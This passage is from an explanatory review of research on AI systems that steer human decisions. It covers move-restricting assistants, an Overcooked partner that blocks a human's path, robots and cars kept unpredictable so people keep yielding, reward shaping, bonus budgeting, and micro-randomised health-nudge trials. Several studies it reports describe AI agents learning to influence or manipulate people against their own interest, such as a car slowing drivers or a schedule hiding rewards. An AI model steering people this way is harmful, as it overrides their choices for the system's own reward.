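The best value of ε depends on how good the AI and the people are, so the system has to find it by trial, playing a complete game with one value of ε each time. The random boost makes the results change gradually with ε, so a trial at one value also gives information about nearby values. The search starts by splitting the range in half and testing the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval that does much worse than the best one, halves the remaining intervals, and tests the new midpoints with more games. Since ε = 0 amounts to letting the AI play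 and ε = 1 to letting the person play, the best setting should do at least as well on average as either alone.

The game shows a forest as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one tile, while the other fires can spread to healthy tiles nearby. A fire burns out after three steps. The system fades the burning tiles that the player may not select. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fires are out.

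In the study, 1,600 people played ten games each, with different values of ε. At the best setting, around 0.1, their reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without the system and 2.31% better than the AI's. The reward counts the tiles that catch fire, so people using the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people playing without it. The AI playing alone would have lost about 28% fewer. The people therefore added something, but most of the improvement came from preventing them from making moves that the AI scored badly.

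The study had no group who saw the AI's favourite tile but remained free to pick another, so its results don't show how much of the benefit advice would have achieved without removing any moves. The search for ε also needs a lot of data. Straitouri and colleagues ran it afterwards on the recorded games, and one run used 30,000 trials, almost twice the 16,000 games people had played. The search produces one setting for all players and situations, though they suggest that a setting for each situation might work better.

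Removing moves is not a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which also excludes banning junk food. A player who can see that the AI has misjudged a fire still can't put water on a faded tile. Straitouri and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their system with tips and recommendations, which people can ignore.

Every interface leaves options out, but this system bans them, because the player cannot select a faded tile. A satnav lists two or three routes out of thousands, yet the driver can still turn down a road that isn't on the list. A button that restored the faded tiles would turn the system into a nudge, because players could then avoid it with one click. The system might still keep much of its effect, since players might seldom press the button, just as people seldom pressed the key for advice in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

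The difference matters most when the AI is wrong. Tuning ε protects people on average, since the best setting would be closer to 1 for a poor AI. But it doesn't protect them in a case where the right move is missing, and in a real fire that case could be the important one. With advice or a button, a person who knew better could still make that move.

### The moves of a partner

A system that works next to a person can influence them without a message or a menu. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI partners for a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions or tomatoes into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. In one version of the task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. The AI could not ask the person to deliver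 it, because it could only move and handle objects.

The AI learned from 25 recordings of two people playing together. In 20 of them, both played by the ordinary rules. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, and the partner didn't know this. None of the recordings showed a player successfully steering the other towards the new goal, but they contained the pieces of a strategy. Sometimes a player picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter, and sometimes a player saw a plate nearby and abandoned another job to use it.

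The algorithm uses Q-values to join these pieces. A plate within the person's reach often leads them to deliver a soup, so the algorithm gives that situation a high value. It then gives a high value to any action that leads to that situation, such as putting the plate there. Because the AI can't experiment during training, the algorithm might overestimate actions that the recordings don't cover, so it lowers their values.

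In one game with a real person, the AI left a plate on the counter near them and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The person dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup that was ready. The tests had ten participants and covered 30 games for each kitchen and each kind of AI. The AI trained in this way earned more with them than AIs that imitated the recorded players or an AI trained by playing with other AIs.

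In a second experiment, the researchers wanted the AI to change the person's plan for the rest of the game, not just the next move. Soups made only of tomatoes now earned double. For the new recordings, the researchers told one player about the bonus and told the other only that they were missing some information. This AI also used the last few moments of play to estimate what its partner was trying to do. When the person seemed to be heading for the onions, the AI stood in the way. Once the person turned to the tomatoes, the AI went back to its own work.

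A better score doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone, because the AI might just have cooked better. To check this, Hong and colleagues paired each AI from the second experiment with a scripted partner that always picked onions and could not be influenced. The AIs all scored about the same, so the advantage with real people probably came from a change in their behavior. Hong and colleagues also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, since a game starts with empty pots and people need time to get used to a partner.

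The plate on the counter is a nudge, like fruit at eye level, because the person could leave it there. Blocking the onions takes an option away for as long as the AI stands there, so it is closer to the faded tiles (whether it is also manipulative is a separate question). In both cases the AI had learned to pursue a real bonus. Hong and colleagues warn that the same skill would do harm if the AI had the wrong goal, citing recommender systems that waste people's time on social media as an example.

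### Robots and people who adapt

An AI can learn to influence people who are trying to beat it. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), 22 people played tag against a virtual robot. In each round, a person chose a hiding place on a circle, and the robot moved to where it predicted they would be. The robot started in the upper half of the circle, so it could reach people sooner if they hid there. The researchers rewarded it for ending close to the person and did not program it to steer anyone. It learned from 15,000 rounds how people's hiding places changed in response to its own moves.

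Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half more often against the new algorithm than against an earlier one, which assumes that everyone reacts in the same way. The new algorithm also caught them 37% more often over the whole study. The rules may have helped it, because Parekh and Losey let people move at most a quarter of the way round the circle between rounds. They set this limit because everyone in early trials fled to the opposite side.

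*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) says that a robot influences a person if its behaviour makes the person act differently and increases the robot's own expected reward. The person doesn't have to benefit. In the paper's driving experiments, participants earned points for making progress along the road, while the autonomous car earned its reward by slowing them down without a crash.

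The standard method treats each encounter as a game in which the car moves first and the person makes the best reply. If the car pulls into the person's lane, the best reply is to slow down. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator, each of whom met the car 36 times. At first people gave way. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car more often, and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so they were probably learning about the car, not just how to drive. The online participants did not show this change at roundabouts, where they had rarely given way to begin with.

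The method fails because it assumes that a person will always react in the same way. The new framework adds two hidden quantities to the model of the driver. The first, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the set of rules by which that strategy changes, such as slowing down whenever the car merges. At each step:

- the person's action depends on the situation and z
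- the next z depends on the situation, both sides' actions, z and φ
- the next φ depends on the situation, both sides' actions and φ

Earlier methods hold φ fixed or omit it. The third line lets the robot predict that merging once will slow the driver down, but that merging every time will teach them to accelerate. The robot can't observe z or φ, so it estimates them from what the person does. It then plans for its total reward over many encounters.

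Solving this model exactly is often impractical, so Sagheb and colleagues used a simplified version for a drone whose path crossed that of people carrying blocks across a room. The drone wanted people to let it go first. Its reward was

usual reward + λ × (the person's uncertainty about the drone's goal),

where λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person was close. Eleven people met each version of the drone 25 times. The unpredictable one spent less time backing away from them than one using the standard method, which always gave way at the same distance.

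Another 20 people then drove alongside three versions of the autonomous car, meeting each version 60 times. The standard car again lost its influence, as did a version with random noise added to its steering and acceleration. The car that used the full framework kept slowing people down and was still crossing in front of them after 30 encounters at an intersection. It also had fewer collisions there than the other two. People rated it the hardest to predict and reported changing their own driving more because of it. Since random noise alone did not preserve the car's influence, the influence seems to have lasted because people could not learn what the car would do next.

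People can also become easier to influence with experience. Bastani and colleagues' players followed the algorithm's strange tip more often as they played more. One likely reason for the difference is that following the tip saved the players time, whereas the drivers lost points by giving way. A robot might keep its influence without being unpredictable if that influence helped the person, but Sagheb and colleagues did not test such a robot.

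## How does a nudge compare with changing the reward function?

The methods described so far mostly leave a task's rewards alone and change what the person knows, which moves they can make, or what happens around them. Reward function modification changes the rewards themselves, for example by giving points for starting a dull job, and then lets the person decide as usual. The changes are in place before the person starts, so the whole task looks different, whereas an action nudge comes only at the moment of choice.

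Changing rewards can backfire, because people may pursue the new reward at the expense of the goal behind it. A firm that pays by the hour gives its staff a reason to work slowly. It therefore helps to know which changes to a reward function are safe.

### Points that leave the best plan unchanged

Pseudo-rewards are points, badges or stars added to a task's real rewards. A result from machine learning called the shaping theorem tells designers how to choose them without changing which plan is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how good it is to be there. The points for moving from state s to state s′ are then

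f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. With points of this form, a plan that is best in the altered task is also best in the original one. No other form guarantees this for every task.

The theorem works because the intermediate potentials cancel out. Without discounting (γ = 1), a person who goes from A to B and then to C gets Φ(B) − Φ(A) plus Φ(C) − Φ(B), which equals Φ(C) − Φ(A). The total added along a route therefore depends only on where it starts and ends. If every route ends in a state with a potential of zero, all routes from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But if a designer gives 5 points for each step forward and takes nothing away for a step back, someone can collect points forever by going back and forth.

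The theorem allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, want the action with the best long-term results to also be the most attractive in the short term. Setting each state's potential to the value of the best plan from that state achieves this. In the rest-or-work task without discounting, states A and B are each worth 10 to someone who plays perfectly, and the end of the task is worth 0.

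| Choice | Real reward | Points | Total shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest in state A | 3 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −7 |
| Work in state A | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| Finish in state B | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The best action now always shows 0, and any other action shows how much worse it is in the long run. Resting shows −7, exactly what the short-sighted person lost earlier by resting.

These points help whether the person is short-sighted or present-biased, so the system doesn't need to know which. Someone who counts only the next reward prefers 0 to −7. Someone who discounts later rewards steeply does too, because no later reward is displayed as more than 0.

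To set the points, the system must already know the best plan and how much each outcome is worth to the person. A system with that knowledge could recommend working instead. The argument for points is that they leave people free to choose and may motivate them where an instruction would not, but this needs evidence.

### Flights, stars and to-do lists

Lieder's group first tested the method in four experiments published in 2019. In one, 186 people flew a plane between six cities for 24 rounds. Each flight made a profit or a loss and had a one-in-six chance of ending the round. Finding the best route took four steps of planning, and people tend to miss such routes when they begin with a loss. The researchers added points to the profits and losses on the map without telling anyone, then scored everybody on the original numbers.

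People who saw the original map lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw the optimal points gained 5.00. A rougher potential, based on each city's distance from the most profitable one, also helped, but less. A fourth group saw a bonus of 50 points for any flight that brought them closer to that city, with no deduction for flying away. This plausible rule doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and it produced no reliable gain. It made a bad shortcut look better than the best route, so even a perfect planner would have chosen the shortcut.

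A second experiment, with 316 people, showed the real payoffs in dollars and the points as stars. When the number of stars combined the payoff and the points, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17. When people had to add the stars to the dollars themselves, they did no better than people without stars. The instructions for the successful version said that always taking the route with more stars would earn the most, so the stars were in effect a recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a clear signal at the moment of choice, but it doesn't establish that points motivate them.

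The to-do list studies are better evidence of that, because the participants knew what they had to do and the difficulty was getting it done. In the first study, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and would receive $20 only if they finished them all. With optimal points shown beside each task, 85.2% finished, compared with 56.1% of those who saw either no points or the same number for every task. The points worked mainly by getting people started. About 87% of those with optimal points completed a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others, and nearly everyone who completed one finished all five.

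The second study doubled the list by adding five assignments that were just as hard but together earned only $1. Only 11.1% of people with optimal points worked on these, compared with 32.6% of people without points. The share was 41.9% among people whose points depended only on how long a task took, though the difference between this group and the group without points may be chance. The optimal points did not reliably increase the share of people who finished the valuable assignments.

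In both studies, the points gave people information as well as a reward. Someone who sees a high number beside one task and a negative number beside another learns which task matters, even if they don't care about points.

### A bonus announced in advance and a bonus at the moment of choice

Points on a screen are free, so a designer can award as many as the theorem requires. Yu and Ho study a system that has a limited budget and can influence the person in two ways.

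With reward function modification, the system adds an amount c(s, a) to the reward for taking action a in state s. The amount can be negative. The person sees only the result,

new reward = R(s, a) + c(s, a),

and plans the whole task with it. The budget B limits the total size of the changes:

sum of |c(s, a)| over all states and actions ≤ B.

With an action nudge, the person plans with the original rewards. On reaching state s at time t, they find that some action carries a bonus c(s, a, t), which cannot be negative, and they choose the action with the highest

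Q(s, a, t) + c(s, a, t).

Here the budget limits what the system expects to pay:

sum over all times and states of p(s, t) × c(s, chosen action, t) ≤ B,

where p(s, t) is the probability that the person is in state s at time t. In both cases the system tries to maximise its own expected reward from what the person does.

Changing a reward therefore affects every plan that includes it, while a nudge affects only the choice where it is given. Suppose the rest-or-work task begins with a choice between starting the task and going home, and going home is worth 11. Someone who gives every reward full weight expects 10 from starting, so they go home. If the system adds 2 to the reward for "work" before they decide, starting is worth 12 and they start. If the system instead gives the 2 as an action nudge in state A, they don't know about it when they first choose, so they go home and never see it.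 The system would have to nudge them at the first choice, where a bonus of 1 is enough.

If people anticipate a bonus on one step, it can change earlier decisions that the designer wanted to leave alone, for example by drawing in people who would have been better off at home. An action nudge avoids this only as long as people don't expect it. A shopper who gets a coupon whenever they hesitate at the checkout will learn to hesitate, much as the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments learned what the autonomous car would do. Once people expect the bonus, they plan around it, and the action nudge becomes a change to the reward function. Yu and Ho's model doesn't include this learning.

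### Finding the best bonuses

Yu and Ho prove that finding the best changes to a reward function is NP-hard. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with an example in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*. A person lands at random in one of many rooms. In each room, the person needs a certain bonus to do what the system wants, and the system gains a certain amount if they do it. The budget doesn't cover the bonuses for every room, so the system has to choose which ones to offer.

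This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items into a bag that holds a limited weight. Choosing the bonus with the highest gain per point first can fail. With a budget of 5 points, a bonus that uses 2 and gains 5 has a higher gain per point than one that uses 5 and gains 10, but choosing it leaves too few points for the second, which gains more overall. Each extra room doubles the number of combinations. Longer tasks are harder still, because changing the reward in one room alters the person's plans in the rooms before it.

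A computer can't easily find the answer by making small improvements, because small adjustments usually have no effect and so don't show which way to search. Raising the bonus for "work" from 2 to 2.9 doesn't change the short-sighted person's choice, since they still see 3 for resting. At 3 they are indifferent, and slightly above 3 they switch to working.

Yu and Ho's solution is to treat the person as slightly unpredictable. They replace the rule "take the best action" with a softmax, which makes better actions more likely:

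probability of action a = e^(βQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(βQ) over all the actions).

The higher β is, the more reliably the person takes the best action. With β = 3, the value Yu and Ho use in their simulations, the short-sighted person responds gradually:

| Bonus for "work" | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person works | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Now every small change has some effect. The algorithm picks a state and an action at random and calculates how a slightly larger bonus there would change the system's expected reward. It adjusts the bonus accordingly and repeats. This search can stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

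Ben-Porat and colleagues offer firmer guarantees for two kinds of task. In the first, every state can be reached from only one other state, so the possible routes form a tree. In the second, each action has a certain outcome and the number of steps is fixed. For trees, their algorithm does at least as well as the best possible use of the budget, if it can exceed that budget by a small percentage.

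Action nudges are easier to plan. Because the person doesn't anticipate them, a nudge in one state leaves the Q-values in all the others unchanged. The system can therefore work out in advance what each one costs:

price of action a = Q(s, the person's usual action, t) − Q(s, a, t).

This assumes that someone who is indifferent does what the system wants, and in practice a tiny extra bonus would settle the matter. The system then has to decide which actions to buy. Yu and Ho let φ(s, a, t) stand for the probability that the person is in state s at time t and takes action a there. The system chooses these probabilities to maximise

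sum of (system's reward for a in s) × φ(s, a, t),

subject to

- sum of (price of a in s at time t) × φ(s, a, t) ≤ B
- the probability of being in each state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before
- the probabilities at the start match where people actually begin

The prices and rewards are fixed numbers, so no two unknowns are multiplied together and the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The knapsack difficulty disappears because the program can mix actions, steering people in a given state toward one action some of the time and another the rest, much as if items could be cut in half to fit the knapsack. Yu and Ho also show that a solution always exists in which such mixtures are uncommon.

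### Which costs less?

Steering the short-sighted person from rest to work takes 3 points of budget, because the person sees a reward of 3 for rest and 0 for work. If a person has a 20% chance of reaching state A, the system expects to use 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points per person on action nudges. Changing the reward function also takes 3 points, but only once for everyone.

| Number of people | Cost of action nudges | Cost of changing the reward |
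|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 60 | 3 |

Nudging people's actions and changing the reward function break even at five people. Yu and Ho reach the same conclusion from 1,000 simulated tasks. Action nudges seemed to achieve more for a given budget, but they use up more of the budget with each new person, while the system may need to change the rewards only once.

This comparison depends on how the changed reward is funded. A website needs to redesign its badges only once, however many people earn them. But if the 3 points are money, the system pays each person who works, which also averages 0.6 per person, so changing the reward no longer has an advantage. Ben-Porat and colleagues also limit the total bonus on offer, but they note that their method works if the limit applies instead to the bonuses people collect. For cash rewards, this second limit seems more realistic.

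The bonus needed also depends on the person. The present-biased person in the earlier table valued resting at 3 and working at 2.5, so a bonus of 0.5 for working is enough. A system that mistook them for the short-sighted person would offer 3, six times what is needed. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a short-sighted person offered 0.5 would go on resting.

A system that assumes people plan perfectly can do even worse. It would predict that the short-sighted person will work anyway and offer nothing, so the person would rest. If the system's goal is for the person to do well, it gets 3 instead of 10. If resting were worth only 0.01, the short-sighted person would still rest, and the system would get a thousandth of what was available. Yu and Ho prove that this fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

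### Three hundred workers on a grid

Yu and Ho tested both methods on 300 online workers, who each played six games on a grid of 100 squares. Every square was worth some points, and a worker's pay rose with their total. To make the workers short-sighted, the researchers showed them only the rewards one, two or three squares away. One group played on the original grid. A second saw rewards that the algorithm had changed. A third played on the original grid but sometimes saw a message that they might get a bonus for moving in a certain direction.

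| | Original grid | Changed rewards | Action nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (points) | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost (points) | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that matched the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that matched a perfect planner | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

Both methods worked. Changing the rewards gained more points in total, while nudging actions gained more per point spent (2.4 compared with 1.9). After subtracting the points spent, the two are almost equal, at 69.2 and 68.9 points. These results don't show which method is better, because Yu and Ho did not give the two equal budgets. They made each budget large enough to produce the best decisions from someone who behaves as the model predicts. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and repeat the test at several budget sizes.

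On the original grid, the short-sighted model correctly predicted little more than half of real people's moves. It did better than the model of a perfect planner, but with so many errors, many of the prices were probably wrong.

Yu and Ho suggest that the match was higher in the nudge group because the message gave workers extra information. Someone who can see only one square ahead and reads that there may be a bonus for going left could reasonably infer that left is a good direction. The payment and the hint came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Adding a fourth group with the same messages and no bonus could have separated them, and that group would have received a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

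That group matters because Yu and Ho compare one kind of payment with another. Their result helps in deciding whether to announce a bonus in advance, but it doesn't show whether a default or a reminder would work as well as either payment.

### Rewards that respond to each choice

To find out how much real-time delivery adds, an experiment needs to hold the amount of reward constant. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that did this. Researchers submitted methods for steering people towards one of two options over 100 choices. Each method had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so neither option was better overall. Some methods fixed the rewards in advance, while others placed the next reward in response to what the person had just done.

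Dan and Loewenstein first tried this on a simulated person who learned from rewards. A simple fixed schedule, which put the favoured option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, led the simulated person to choose the favoured option 55% of the time. A fixed schedule designed with an accurate model of how the person learned raised this to 64%, and one that responded to each choice raised it to 70%. With the wrong model, the fixed schedule reached 53% and the responsive one 52%, so responding in real time helped only when the model was accurate.

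The competition with real people had a similar result. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning method, which people followed in 69.8% of their choices, about five points more than the best fixed schedule. The two differed in design as well as responsiveness, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of responsiveness.

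The winning method gave people a pattern to follow by rewarding the favoured option at regular intervals, which slowly grew longer. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The method placed many of the other option's rewards at moments when the person was sure to be choosing the favoured one. The person never found those rewards, so the other option looked worse than it was.

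This cost people money. Among people who faced the winning method, those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. The total on offer was the same for everyone, so a budget limit alone would not have prevented this loss.

The winners based their method on a general idea about what attracts people, without a numerical model of learning, and take their success as support for that approach. The organisers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes instead that numerical models were the most successful way to shape choices. Either way, the task had two buttons and one-cent rewards, and people could base their choices only on the rewards they found.

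A changed reward function can also respond in real time. In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021) used a 15-second game in which players touched targets that appeared at random. The researchers wanted people to touch as many targets as possible, but told them only to score points. They recorded expert players, worked out a reward function that would explain their movements, and used it to set the value of each target for new players. A target's value depended partly on how the player was moving the cursor, so it changed from moment to moment. Players could see the value from how full the target looked.

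Some of the groups with altered points touched more targets than players with ordinary points did. The rule was in place from the start, as in reward function modification, but its effects appeared during play, as a nudge's do. Both of Yu and Ho's methods can therefore respond to what the person does, and the important difference between them is whether the person can plan for the reward.

### Raising patience or lowering the burden

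When someone keeps putting off a task, adding a reward is only one remedy. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, model tasks that take sustained effort before they pay off, such as physiotherapy for an injured shoulder. One patient may skip exercises because recovery seems too distant to matter, and another because the exercises are so unpleasant. At each step, the system can do one of three things:

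- raise the person's discount factor γ for a moment, for instance with a guided exercise in imagining the future
- lower the burden of the next step, for instance by offering a badge
- do nothing, which saves the cost of intervening

The person moves along a chain of states towards the goal and can give up on the way. If each session always brings one step of progress, the value of carrying on with m steps to go is

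V = γ^m × (value of the goal) − burden × (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

The first part is the discounted goal, and the second is the discounted effort of all the steps before it. In an invented example, the goal is worth 10, each session has a burden of 1, γ is 0.5 and giving up is worth 0. The system can raise γ to 0.7 or cut the burden to 0.2.

| Steps to the goal | No help | Patience raised | Burden lowered | What the system should do |
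|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −1.09 | −0.08 | nothing, because neither works |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.13 | 0.25 | lower the burden |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.24 | 0.90 | whichever is cheaper |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 2.20 | nothing, because the person carries on anyway |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.80 | nothing, because the person carries on anyway |

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy always limits intervention to a single window on the way to the goal. Before the window, no intervention is effective or worthwhile, and after it, the person needs no help. The window can be empty, and its position depends on the person. In one of their examples, a very impatient person who finds each step very burdensome needs help only at the last step, and only to become more patient. When the burden is light, the system can help the same impatient person from the start by making it lighter.

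In this model, the system lowers the burden for one step only, but the person plans as if it will stay low. Four steps from the goal, the help works only because of this mistake. If the person knew that the next three sessions would be as unpleasant as ever, carrying on would be worth −0.45 to them and they would give up. Three steps from the goal, the help would work even without the mistake, since carrying on would be worth 0.30 to someone who knew that the relief was temporary. In Yu and Ho's model, by contrast, people never expect a bonus to come again.

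Nofshin and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated people. A system that used the simple chain learned what a person needed faster than systems that started with no such model. It still did better than the alternatives in nine of 12 tests in which the simulated people differed slightly from the model. Larger differences often removed the advantage, and the system did badly when it misjudged how far someone was from their goal. The model assumes that interventions don't wear off with repetition, although research on health apps has found that they do. The researchers say such a system should help only people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal.

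Another remedy is to alter the steps themselves. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) considers an engineer who gives full weight to the next piece of work and half weight to everything after it. In an invented example, one plan takes 2 hours now and 12 later, while another takes 8 now and 2 later. The first feels like 2 + 6 = 8 hours and the second like 8 + 1 = 9, so the engineer picks the first, which takes four hours longer. Splitting the 8-hour job into two 4-hour jobs makes the second plan feel like 4 + (4 + 2)/2 = 7 hours. The engineer now picks the shorter plan, although the work, their pay and their patience haven't changed.

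### Points against reminders

Few experiments compare a nudge in the ordinary sense with a change in rewards. The Danish pension figures in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* favoured the nudge, but they compare a default with a tax subsidy, and a default can achieve the desired outcome without any effort from the person. Lieder and colleagues' 2024 trial is closer to the repeated effort in Nofshin and colleagues' model, and it favoured the rewards.

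The researchers recruited 132 people to try to drink water at a chosen moment each day, such as the first bite of lunch. Every day for three weeks, a chatbot asked all of them whether they had done it. One group got nothing more. A second also got a daily reminder and a message of praise or encouragement. A third got the reminders, the messages and points.

The number of points came from a model of how habits form, in which habit strength s runs from 0 to 1. With the trial's settings, each success closes a tenth of the gap between s and 1, and each failure takes away a tenth of s. People earn the most points for a success when the habit is weak, and generally lose more for a failure as it grows stronger. Someone who had succeeded on two of the previous seven days started at s = 2/7, so they would earn 13 × (1 − 2/7) ≈ 9 points for a success and lose 4 for a failure.

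People who received points reported success on an average of 14.71 of the 21 days, compared with 11.64 days in each of the other groups. The reminders and messages alone made no measurable difference. People who got them without points also used the chatbot on fewer days, which may explain part of their gap with the points group. Chatbot use is less likely to explain the gap between the first group and the points group, because both used the chatbot about equally often.

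The points depended on what people told the chatbot, so some may have falsely reported success to avoid losing points. No group received points chosen in a simpler way, so the trial can't show that the formula mattered. However, in the earlier to-do list study, giving equal points for every task had no effect. The benefit also ended when the points stopped. In the weeks after the trial, all three groups drank water about equally often, and their habits had strengthened by similar amounts.

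## How is the effect of a nudge measured?

Lieder and colleagues could tell that reminders made no difference to how often people drank water only because one group in their trial received no reminders. Someone who drinks more after a reminder might have done so anyway. To be certain, a researcher would have to observe the same person at the same moment with and without the reminder, which is impossible.

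The effect of a nudge on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is what the person does with the nudge and Y(0) is what they do without it. We can observe only one of the two. Comparing people who paid attention to a nudge with people who didn't does not reliably measure the effect. *NudgeRank* (2024), which describes a system that picks daily health nudges for app users, reports that people who opened more of the nudges were also more active. The nudges may have made them more active, but active people may also be more likely to open a message about exercise.

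A lottery solves the problem for groups. If chance decides who gets the nudge, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded. Then

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and the average of each group estimates one of the two terms on the right. The method also works for AI advisers, where a lottery can decide which option the adviser favours. But it gives only the average. If a nudge raises the share of people who choose an option from 40% to 50%, it may have moved ten people in a hundred towards the option, or thirty towards it and twenty away.

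### Drawing lots at every decision

The Alibaba trial randomly assigned workers once, which shows whether having the assistant helped. But a real-time system can nudge the same person hundreds of times, and its designer also needs to know when the nudges work. In a micro-randomised trial, the system randomises again at every decision point, meaning every moment when it could send a nudge. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the design. Researchers compare moments with a nudge to moments without one, and randomisation makes the two sets of moments alike on average, just as it does with groups of people. The system skips randomisation when a nudge would be unsafe, for example while the person is driving.

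Each nudge has an immediate outcome, such as the number of steps someone takes in the next half hour, while the designer's real aim may be years away, such as a healthier heart. At decision point t, the effect on the immediate outcome Y is

effect(t) = E[Y with a nudge at t − Y without a nudge at t].

The average covers everyone the system could have nudged at that moment, whatever nudges earlier lotteries sent them. Averaging effect(t) over the whole trial gives a single number for the nudge. Qian and colleagues call this a causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule. It is therefore the effect of a nudge sent among many others. The same message might have a larger effect if it came once a week, because people stop noticing frequent messages or find them irritating.

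Comparing average outcomes with and without a nudge gives a misleading estimate of its effect if the chance of a nudge varies with circumstances that also affect the outcome. Suppose someone takes 300 steps after each decision point on dry days and 100 on wet days, half the days are dry, and prompts have no effect. If the system sends a prompt 80% of the time on dry days and 20% of the time on wet days, the average after a prompt is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 = 260 steps and the average without one is 140, so prompts appear to add 120 steps.

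The remedy is to divide each observation by the probability of the action the system took, which gives more weight to unlikely actions. Both averages then come to 200. Qian and colleagues' method uses weights for this purpose. Weighting works only if the system records its probabilities and makes its choices partly at random. If a system always sends a prompt on dry days and never on wet ones, there are no days with the same weather on which to compare sending a prompt with not sending one.

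### Walking prompts that wore off

The standard example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Its first trial, published in 2018, ran for six weeks with 44 people. Five times a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, with a 0.6 probability of sending one. Half of the suggestions were to walk for two to five minutes, and half were to break up sitting with a minute or two of movement. The immediate outcome was the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) counts 7,770 possible decision points for 37 participants, and this large number made a usable estimate possible with so few people.

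| Suggestion | Average effect over six weeks | Effect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | +35 steps (14%) | +167 steps (66%) |
| Walk | +59 steps (24%) | +271 steps (107%) |
| Break up sitting | none detectable | – |

Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 35 steps about six times in a hundred, so the evidence for the overall average is not strong. There is much better evidence of an effect at the start and of a benefit from walking suggestions.

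The effect seems more likely to have dropped sharply at first and then leveled off than to have fallen in a straight line. A straight-line fall from 167 steps that still averaged 35 would have reached zero after about four weeks and then turned negative, meaning that a suggestion made people walk less. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) uses the same data to examine the shape of the decline. In a study separate from HeartSteps, *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, Figueroa and colleagues (2022) sent messages to 93 students and also found that any benefit decreased with time.

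Measuring only the half hour after a prompt can also mislead when the nudge's effect doesn't fade. Someone who takes a walk at lunch because of a prompt may skip their usual walk after dinner, and researchers would record a gain even though the day's total is the same. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines such substitution as a reason nudges achieve less than expected when many people receive them. To detect it, researchers have to randomize between people as well and follow them for longer.

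### Prompts chosen by an algorithm

Google did this with 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers in the first half of 2024. Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, report the results. One group received no nudges. The other three got one message a day for 60 days, in the morning or the afternoon, all from the same stock. What differed was how the system picked the message and the time:

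- at random
- by a fixed rule, using the person's answers to a survey about what kept them from exercising
- by a reinforcement learning algorithm, whose reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual number

In 70% or 80% of cases, the algorithm sent the kind of message it predicted would work best. Otherwise it picked one at random so that it could keep learning.

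| Extra steps a day, compared with no nudges | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | +78 | +63 |
| Fixed rule | +58 | +75 |
| Algorithm | +296 | +210 |

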